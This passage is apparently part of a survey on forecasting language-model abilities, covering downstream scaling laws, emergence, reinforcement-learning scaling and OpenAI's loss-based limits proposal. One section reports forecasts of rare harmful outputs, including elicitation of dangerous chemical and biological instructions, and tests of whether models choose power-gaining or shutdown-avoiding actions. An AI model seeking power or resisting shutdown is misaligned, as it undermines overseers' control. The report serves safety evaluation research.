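Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good. The team, at Apple, predicts accuracy directly from compute with the formula

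−log(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. It resembles the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming forecast, but it takes the logarithm of the score itself instead of averaging the logarithms for individual problems, so it predicts the number that developers publish. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

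As with OpenAI's formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the left side by the same proportion. In a made-up example where ten times the compute raises the rescaled accuracy from 20 to 40 percent, the next two tenfold increases raise it to 59 and then 74 percent.

The team trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. ARC Challenge, the worst case for the ladder, had an error of only 0.7 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. On programming problems, the error was 1.7 points for HumanEval and 1.5 points for LBPP. The LBPP error looks small because scores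 on that benchmark were low, but it was 13 percent of the score.

They then compared several methods on the same runs. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for a two-step forecast with an S-shaped curve and 4.4 for one with a straight line. A more flexible formula, with a bend in the curve, fitted the smaller runs better than the simple one but predicted the larger runs slightly worse, with an error of 2.0 points. A scaling law that more closely fits the data used to build it may therefore not predict larger runs more accurately.

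The comparison doesn't show whether one step is better than two. An extrapolation factor of 6.7 is much smaller than the ladder's 80 to 590 or Meta's 3,800, and a formula that works over a short distance may be less accurate over a long one. Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy in a single step and reported average errors of more than 30 points. They fitted seven constants to 16 finished models, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more runs. The simplicity of the formula may matter as much as the number of steps.

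Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for model size and training tokens, as DeepMind did for loss, so that it can account for different amounts of training text. Its average error was 1.8 points on runs they had not used to fit it. Another version predicts how often a model solves a programming problem when it has several attempts, which matters because a developer can often raise a score by allowing more attempts. Its error on HumanEval was 2.8 points.

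The team used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the formula doesn't help while a score is still flat. Like OpenAI's formula, it assumes a perfect score is possible, though the researchers offer a variant with a lower maximum. When they switched to training data without the programming and mathematics texts, the scores on those subjects stayed at chance level. They don't give ranges for their predictions, and a registered forecast would need those ranges. Their results are backtests on runs they had set aside.

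### Forecasts from the first part of a run

Krajewski and colleagues found that the choice of soft metric made little difference when predicting accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports much larger differences in a test on a single run, the training of OLMo 3 7B, which extrapolated the model's accuracy to later points in the run. On ARC Challenge, two formulas based on loss had typical errors of 13 and 7 points, while an alternative soft metric had an error of 2 points. The order reversed on ARC Easy, where the alternative missed by about 5 points and the formula that had done worst on ARC Challenge missed by only 0.1. A forecaster who chose the soft metric for its success on one benchmark could therefore have done badly on a very similar one. The test was a backtest from partway through a run, and its method could not have produced a forecast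 before the run began.

In the methods described so far, a person picks a formula and fits its constants. Other researchers train a program to learn the pattern from records of past runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* describes two such predictors. NCPL takes the numerical settings of a run, such as the learning rate and model size, and predicts how far the result will depart from a fitted scaling law. NeuNeu uses signals recorded during training to predict accuracy on benchmarks.

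The paper itself mainly tests general-purpose language models. The researchers gave 11 of them the first 20 percent of each of 682 finished runs, along with the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the code. The models had to predict the rest of each curve, an extrapolation factor of five within each run. The researchers scored the forecasts by their skill relative to a baseline that repeats the last reading.

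On smooth loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a skill of 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 0.65. The best curve-fitting program, which used only the curve, reached 0.62, so the language models gained little from knowing what the experiment was. Their advantage was clearer in reinforcement learning, where the curve shows a noisy reward instead of a loss. The best language model reached 0.43 there, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program, and about a third of that advantage came from reading the description and code. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 on runs uploaded by hobbyists and others with few recorded readings. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail, although that is one of the main things a developer would want to know.

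Including records of related runs in the prompt reduced the error in predicting loss curves by 39 percent, while tools for searching the literature and running code added little. A much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, matched the best language model at predicting loss curves after training on public records of runs. A company with years of private records could presumably train a better one.

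One of the experiments comes closer to a forecast made before a run. The researchers trained a set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20 percent of training, so the early curves didn't reflect it. They then described the change to language models and asked which run in each pair would end with the better result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right about all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20 percent mark was right 46 percent of the time. Ranking two runs is easier than predicting a number, but the result suggests that these models' predictions draw on information about how training works that isn't visible in the curve.

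The researchers fixed their three main test sets with cryptographic fingerprints before they evaluated any model, which shows that nobody swapped in easier runs afterwards. The runs had already finished, however, so the results are backtests. Using a language model as the forecaster is a further reason to prefer runs that have not happened yet, because its training data may include the records of past public runs.

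The table gives the status, extrapolation factor and error of the main results. For forecasts made partway through a run, the extrapolation factor is the run's total compute divided by the compute used up to the last measurement in the fit.

| Forecast | Status | Extrapolation factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ARC Challenge | Published with the result; no dated record | 3,800 (first step) | "Slightly" too low |
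| Bhagia and colleagues, eight benchmarks, 7B and 13B | Backtest | 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
| Bhagia and colleagues, MMLU answered by letter | Backtest from partway through the run | 2 and 4 | 0.3 and 0.4 points |
| Ruan and colleagues, 20 later models | Formulas registered; they require the finished model's scores on other benchmarks | Up to 450 (1,800 for arithmetic) | Accurate on four "emergent" tasks, "a bit off" for plain prompting |
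| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | Backtest | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average |
| *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, losses and rewards | Backtest from partway through the run | 5 | Best skill 0.66 on losses, 0.43 on rewards |

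## 2023 to 2026: which abilities resist prediction, and why

The two-step forecasts in the previous section missed some benchmark scores by ten points or more, and no method covered there could predict when a score stuck at the level of guessing would begin to rise. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such failures, and what a developer can do depends on which one applies. A developer can replace a poor measure before registering a forecast, but can do little about an ability that depends on luck during training.

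### Tests that count only complete success

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model has the same probability p of getting each one right. The model then completes the whole task with probability p^10. If a larger model raises p from 0.80 to 0.95, the probability of completing the task rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

| Success on each step | Average number of failed steps | Success on the whole task |
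|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this kind of arithmetic lies behind many reported emergent abilities. As a model's loss falls smoothly, its chance of getting any one token right rises smoothly too. But a test that demands L correct tokens gives a score of about p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. (They acknowledge that the tokens are not really independent.)

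"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved steadily with size. The paper also used longer tests, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on 100 questions, which looks the same as having no ability. With enough questions, every model in the family did better than chance.

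Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, the source of many reported jumps. More than 92 percent of the jumps that earlier researchers had labelled by hand occurred under two measures: whether the model's top choice is right, and whether its output matches the target exactly. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped on some tasks under the first measure, but not under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the models gave each option.

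Schaeffer and colleagues also screened BIG-Bench automatically, but this evidence is weaker. Their screen divides the total improvement by the typical step from one model to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Their value on the screen is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, even though the last step is plainly a jump.

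Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, replied to such arguments in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 does little to show whether a model can add. Similarly, an attacker who needs ten steps to break into a network gains little from a model that usually fails at two of them, unless the attacker can do those two without help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may be inherently all-or-nothing.

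A forecaster can accept both that the jump in the whole-task score is real for the user and that a smooth measure of the steps may help to predict it. Wei agreed that such a measure would be very valuable, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. The two-step forecasts have since provided some such evidence.

However, an error in forecasting success on each step becomes a larger error in forecasting success on the whole task. If a developer forecasts p = 0.95 and the model reaches 0.93, success on the ten-step task is 0.48 instead of 0.60. Success on the whole task also depends on whether failures cluster in the same attempts. With p = 0.95 on every step, it could be as low as 0.50 if no attempt fails at more than one step, or as high as 0.95 if all the failures fall in the same attempts. To forecast whole tasks, a developer therefore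 has to measure how failures cluster in small models and hope that the pattern persists in the large one.

The developer also has to know what the steps are. A blog post, Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly, so a coach who measures height can anticipate success. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows which simpler quantities to measure, especially before any model has solved the task. A developer may therefore forecast loss accurately and still not know which new tasks a model will solve with ten times the compute.

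### Jumps that remain under softer measures

On some tasks, even a soft metric jumps. Wei gives the example of transcribing words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a sharp kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The researchers tested models at many points during training and found that accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also saw a jump in a probability-based measure on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

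Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, dispute that MMLU is unpredictable and attribute much of the trouble to the question format. They compared three formats:

- **Answering with a letter.** Scale explained only 28 percent of the variation in loss on the answers, but the best model scored 82.0 percent.
- **Scoring the text of each answer, without showing the options.** Scale explained 68 percent, but the best score fell to 57.7 percent.
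- **Showing the lettered options and scoring the letter together with its text.** Scale explained 61 percent, and the best score was 81.3 percent.

Part of the jump on MMLU may come from small models that know some of the answers but can't yet use the multiple-choice letters. The third format would suit a registered forecast better than the first, since it shows a much clearer trend and lowers accuracy by less than a point.

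Chance can affect whether and when a model learns an ability, and this is harder to remove by design. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting values. On an addition task, the models fell into separate clusters of successes and failures. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect during training, in Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task, and the timing varied with the seed.

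The share of seeds that succeed rises with model size, so the average over many seeds can rise smoothly even though each individual model's performance jumps. Suppose seven out of ten models of a certain size solve a task perfectly and the other three fail completely. A forecast that the next model will score 70 percent would match the average but be wrong for every model. A better forecast would give a 70 percent chance of success, but a developer who trains the large model once can't tell from the result whether that probability was right. The Pythia models in the study had at most 410 million parameters, so it is unclear how much the random seed still matters at the largest scales.

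### Wrong answers that compete with the right one

Two-step forecasts usually start from the probability a model gives to the right answer, but the score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how the model divides the rest of the probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent and the three wrong ones 25, 25 and 20 percent, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 40 percent but one of the wrong ones 50 percent, so it picks the wrong one. The loss on the right answer improves from 1.20 to 0.92, but the score on the question drops from one to zero.

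In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the choice of metric affects how closely a model family's results on each question track compute, using five model families and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the metric was the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. That fell to about 40 percent when the metric was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the available options. Accuracy tracked compute less closely still.

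Switching to the Brier score did not restore the link, although the same score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's performance in the 2023 paper. A measure can therefore change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, shifts in probability among wrong answers needn't cancel out over thousands of questions, because a shift changes the score only if one of those answers is close to overtaking the right one. Right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute increases, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, though they don't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

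The S-shaped curve in a two-step forecast accounts for this competition only indirectly, through how strongly wrong answers competed in the models used to fit it. It will mislead if a larger model divides probability among the answers differently. This may be one reason why the forecasts Bhagia and colleagues made from a ladder of small models were inaccurate on ARC Challenge, even when the second step used the true loss. Programming tests avoid this problem but bring back all-or-nothing scoring.

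### Trends that depend on the set-up

Even with a sensible measure, a score may not follow any usable trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) did. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

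Small changes in method, such as measuring loss on a different text, could alter the trend. The researchers compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

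Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with a second team's on ten tasks both had used, and the trends clearly differed on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in those of the second team, which gave its models more answers to choose from. On BoolQ, the second team's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

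The 39 percent figure describes one collection of tasks and one type of curve, not how many abilities anyone can predict. Some of the sudden breakthroughs might fit an S-shaped curve instead. The BoolQ case also shows that a trend may be missing only because the models were too similar. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may help. But their results show that a developer can't assume another team's trend will hold for its own models. The developer should check each trend on its own small models, and its registered forecast should specify details as minor as the number of answer options.

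Held and colleagues attribute most of the erratic trends to prompt formats and measures, and they report smooth scaling on various tasks besides MMLU. They also show that a smooth overall trend can hide changes in its parts. They measured how well models predict written English from different countries. Among models trained on one collection of openly licensed text, the smallest did worse on English from Singapore than on English from Nigeria, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. A forecast of average loss alone would not have revealed this reversal.

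Poorly tuned small models are another source of irregular trends. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters while varying hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. They could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale. With 64 combinations they got a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were especially sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9 percent of the random combinations brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

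This helps more with the first step of a forecast, from compute to loss, than with the second. The largest model in the study had only 268 million parameters, and the researchers warn that small errors compound in extrapolation. They also accept that better measures reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity in task scores.

Another response is to stop looking for one formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no simple family of curves can describe performance that improves on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others. They instead use NeuNeu, the trained predictor mentioned in the previous section. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-shaped curves. But NeuNeu extrapolates from earlier measurements, so a developer would need results from the first part of a run before using it.

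### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the problem, while a service that handles ten million queries daily will produce about ten such answers a day. Here the model is already finished, and the developer has to extrapolate from a small number of queries to a very large one.

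Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their method on the fact that a model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This can be well above zero even for a query that failed when a tester tried it once. Most of the danger tends to come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the team, mainly at Anthropic, forecasts how high these will go as the number of queries grows. The formula amounts to

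−ln(p_max) = Bn^(−β)

where p_max is the elicitation probability of the worst query to expect among n, and B and β are fitted constants. It has the same shape as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming results, with the number of queries in place of compute.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries works once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The left side therefore falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, the worst of 100,000 queries will work about once in 50 attempts. An attacker who kept repeating that query would soon succeed, even though a tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

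Jones and colleagues fitted the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each small sample. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, they used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent did, but some of the misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

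Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard statistical distribution to all the queries.

The team also tested whether instructions giving a model a particular job, such as health assistant, would make it choose actions that gained it power or kept it from being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were artificial and had only two answers, so they may not reflect how the model would behave in real use.

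All of these tests drew the small sample and the large one from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so the worst query in deployment may be of a kind missing from the sample. The largest extrapolation was also only about a thousandfold, whereas a popular service receives billions of queries. A developer could register such a forecast before release and check it against later use, but to make one before training, the developer would first have to predict the elicitation probabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

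### Attempts to foresee a jump

If a score is flat across all small models, a forecaster can make the task easier until the score starts to change. Snell and colleagues do this by fine-tuning models, or training them further, on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples made the improvement begin earlier.

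They describe a task score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then fit a curve to how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k(ln D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants. Extending this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a prediction of when an ordinary model will start to improve.

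Backtests on the OpenLLaMA family fitted the curves to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion. A prediction counted as successful if the predicted loss at the bend was within 0.1 of the true value. Predictions met that standard using models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and 2.3 and 1.9 times less on two other tasks. The GSM8K figure is somewhat generous, because a forecast from slightly stronger models failed before a later one succeeded.

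Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the hard programming problems in the APPS benchmark. The researchers predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta scaled up the same recipe. A 325-billion-parameter model would have a loss only about 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1 in the loss would mean a large error in model size. The researchers contrast their extrapolation by a factor of about four with the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which concerned problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

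*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the task easier by adding hints instead of changing the model. The researchers create versions of a benchmark with different amounts of help, then fit accuracy as a function of the amount of help and model size. The fit can forecast accuracy on the original, unhinted benchmark even if every small model scores zero on it. The median error for the largest model was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. In the paper's main example, the standard law predicted scores that were too high. Both approaches assume that help and scale act in related ways, which may not hold if a task requires something that neither hints nor fine-tuning can give a small model.

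A different approach is to look inside the model for a component that forms before the ability does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with preregistered rules on new training runs. The ability was induction, which lets a model that has seen a sequence once continue it when it starts to repeat. Researchers already knew that a component that attends to the previous token tends to form first.

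Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seeds. The component formed a median of 975 training steps (about 15 percent of the run) before induction appeared. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

Howe then settled on a rule that predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear in each run, recorded it publicly and tested it on new runs. The ability appeared within the window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in the control runs, which Howe had set up so that induction could not develop.

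The rule failed two further tests. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten control runs. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay, so a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the ability would appear. Howe instead predicted that it would appear at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this new rule passed a further blind test on five runs.

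The study sets a high standard for registration, because Howe reports the failed predictions as well as the successes. But its evidence covers only one ability, in two-layer models that Howe trained on a single consumer graphics card. Howe says the study doesn't establish that the method works for frontier models. For most worrying abilities, nobody knows of a component that forms first, and a company that trains one large model has no control runs in which the ability can't develop. The dated records are also in Howe's own public repository, not with a third party.

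Even if the method worked on large models, its warnings would come late. Under the proportional rule, the warning for an ability that appears on day 50 of a run would come on about day 42. Eight days might be enough for the developer to pause the run and prepare safeguards, but the warning would come too late to help decide whether to start the run.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

Every method in this section requires someone to have identified the ability first. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, hints require a benchmark, and Jones and colleagues need a way to recognise the behaviour in a model's output. Wei points out that nobody has tested every possible task, so nobody knows everything that existing models can do. If someone writes a test only after the run has begun, perhaps because the new model did something unexpected, the developer can't have registered a predicted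 score for it beforehand.

If the developer keeps its small models, it can run such a test on them, extrapolate, and see whether the trend would have predicted the large model's score. This backtest comes too late to warn anyone, but it can show whether the registered forecasts covered only the easy cases, which is a risk because people tend to write tests for abilities they already expect. If scores on the later tests are much harder to predict, the developer's record of successful forecasts overstates how well it can foresee what its next model will do.

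## 2024 to 2026: post-training loosens the tie between loss and ability

Most of the forecasts described so far concern pretrained models, whose scores a developer predicts from compute or loss. From late 2024, OpenAI and its competitors made their models much more capable after pretraining by turning them into reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To forecast what such a model can do, a developer also has to know how much reinforcement learning it will get and how long its reasoning on each problem can be.

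In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that succeeded more likely. Pretraining loss describes the model before this stage, so it stays the same however long the stage lasts. The time a model spends thinking can also vary after training is over. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent with a smaller computing budget and 87 percent with the largest, according to *o3 is important, but not because of benchmarks*, a commentary on the model's announcement. Both scores belong to the same model, so a forecast of its loss could not have predicted the difference between them.

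Total training compute can mislead a forecaster too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A scaling law based on total compute would predict almost no gain from such a small increase. Compute budgets for reinforcement learning have grown quickly, rising more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

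### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run from its early part

Khatri and colleagues, a team mostly from Meta and several universities, wanted to make reinforcement learning as predictable as pretraining. They describe a model's progress with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on a set of held-out problems, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Unlike pretraining loss, a success rate has an upper limit of 100 percent, and the team found that this curve gave more stable fits than a power law.

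They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and held back 1,000 problems for validation. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each validation problem 16 times. In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated to 100,000. In another, with a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The later results followed both curves closely.

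These forecasts were made partway through a run and extrapolated by factors of 2 and about 2.8, compared with 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Such forecasts can help a developer decide partway through a costly run whether to continue it, but not whether to start it.

Small changes to the recipe can move the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A recipe that scores higher in short runs can therefore score lower in long ones, so the team recommends comparing fitted ceilings instead of early scores. Some recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a curve fitted to their earlier progress would not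 have predicted.

The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the larger model in Khatri's experiments needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake the smaller one. To forecast a new flagship model from small ones, a developer would need to know how each model approaches its ceiling and how that ceiling rises with model size and better pretraining.

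Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), progress usually flattens only late in training, beyond the budget of most runs, and several teams assume that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The choice between this rule and an S-shaped curve matters little for short extrapolations. Suppose a model solves 33.3, 40 and 46.7 percent of the problems after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours (invented numbers). Both an S-shaped curve with a start of 20 percent and a ceiling of 60 percent and a rule of 6.7 points per doubling fit all three results. At 40,000 GPU-hours, the curve predicts 52 percent and the rule 53. At 160,000, the curve predicts 58 percent and the rule 67, which is above the curve's ceiling.

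In the paper's tests, both formulas fitted the early data almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in programming and planning. A test at twice the compute, like Khatri's largest, can hardly show which formula is right, and their predictions would differ greatly at the extrapolation factors developers use for pretraining.

### OpenAI links its losses to abilities

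Pretraining therefore remained the stage that developers could forecast best. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was also the best stage for measuring progress. The essay gives the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, expressed as log-perplexity (another name for loss), and links them to what the models could do. As in its GPT-4 forecast, OpenAI measured loss on its own held-out code, using a fixed snapshot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

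| Loss | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

If these figures use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, again as a geometric average. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent, and 0.69 to 50 percent. Those numbers give no reason to expect a model to start solving open problems at 47 percent. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said more sharply that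 nobody on Earth had predicted it, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

All the filled rows of the table thus describe results that were already known. Only the last row is a prediction, and OpenAI may be able to check it soon. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, gives losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Another drop of the same size would bring the loss to 0.703, almost inside the window.

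Pachocki's warning may be right, but it is incomplete as a registered prediction. It has a date, a public record and a range of losses, but Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Almost any impressive new result at a loss of 0.69 could therefore count as a success. OpenAI could make a testable version by listing problems that its current models can't solve and registering how many it expects a model at 0.69 to solve, with a stated amount of post-training. That would still leave out abilities nobody has thought of, which concern Pachocki most.

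Pachocki's essay proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. The proposal also didn't settle who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

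There is a good case for using loss in this way. Loss still distinguishes one generation of models from the next, whereas benchmarks for GPT-2 would be useless for current models. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model has not yet acquired some of its most dangerous skills. If new abilities do tend to follow improvements in loss, a limit on loss would also guard against abilities that no test covers. Loss also reflects better algorithms, whether people or AI systems invent them. Pachocki expects this to matter because AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

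A limit on compute lacks this property. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOPs. 机器之心 points out that state laws in California and New York begin to treat a model as a frontier model at this threshold. Even Pachocki's main critic agrees that loss is now a better guide to a model's abilities than its training compute.

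### One score from many benchmarks

That critic was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. His objection depends on comparing loss with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

Developers need such a score because benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. When nearly every new model scores 95 percent on a test, the test can't show which is better, and an older model may never have taken the harder test that replaced it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to join the tests together. It became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In a standard form,

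score = σ(s(θ − d))

where θ is the ability of the model, d the difficulty of the benchmark, s its steepness and σ the same S-shaped function as before. A program estimates all of these values together from a large table of models and scores, most of whose cells can be empty.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150 and a steepness of 0.1 (invented numbers). A model that scores 73 percent on the easier one has an ability of 140, because σ(1) is 0.73. The formula implies a score of about 27 percent on the harder one, even if nobody has run that test. The common scale requires enough models that have been tested on both benchmarks.

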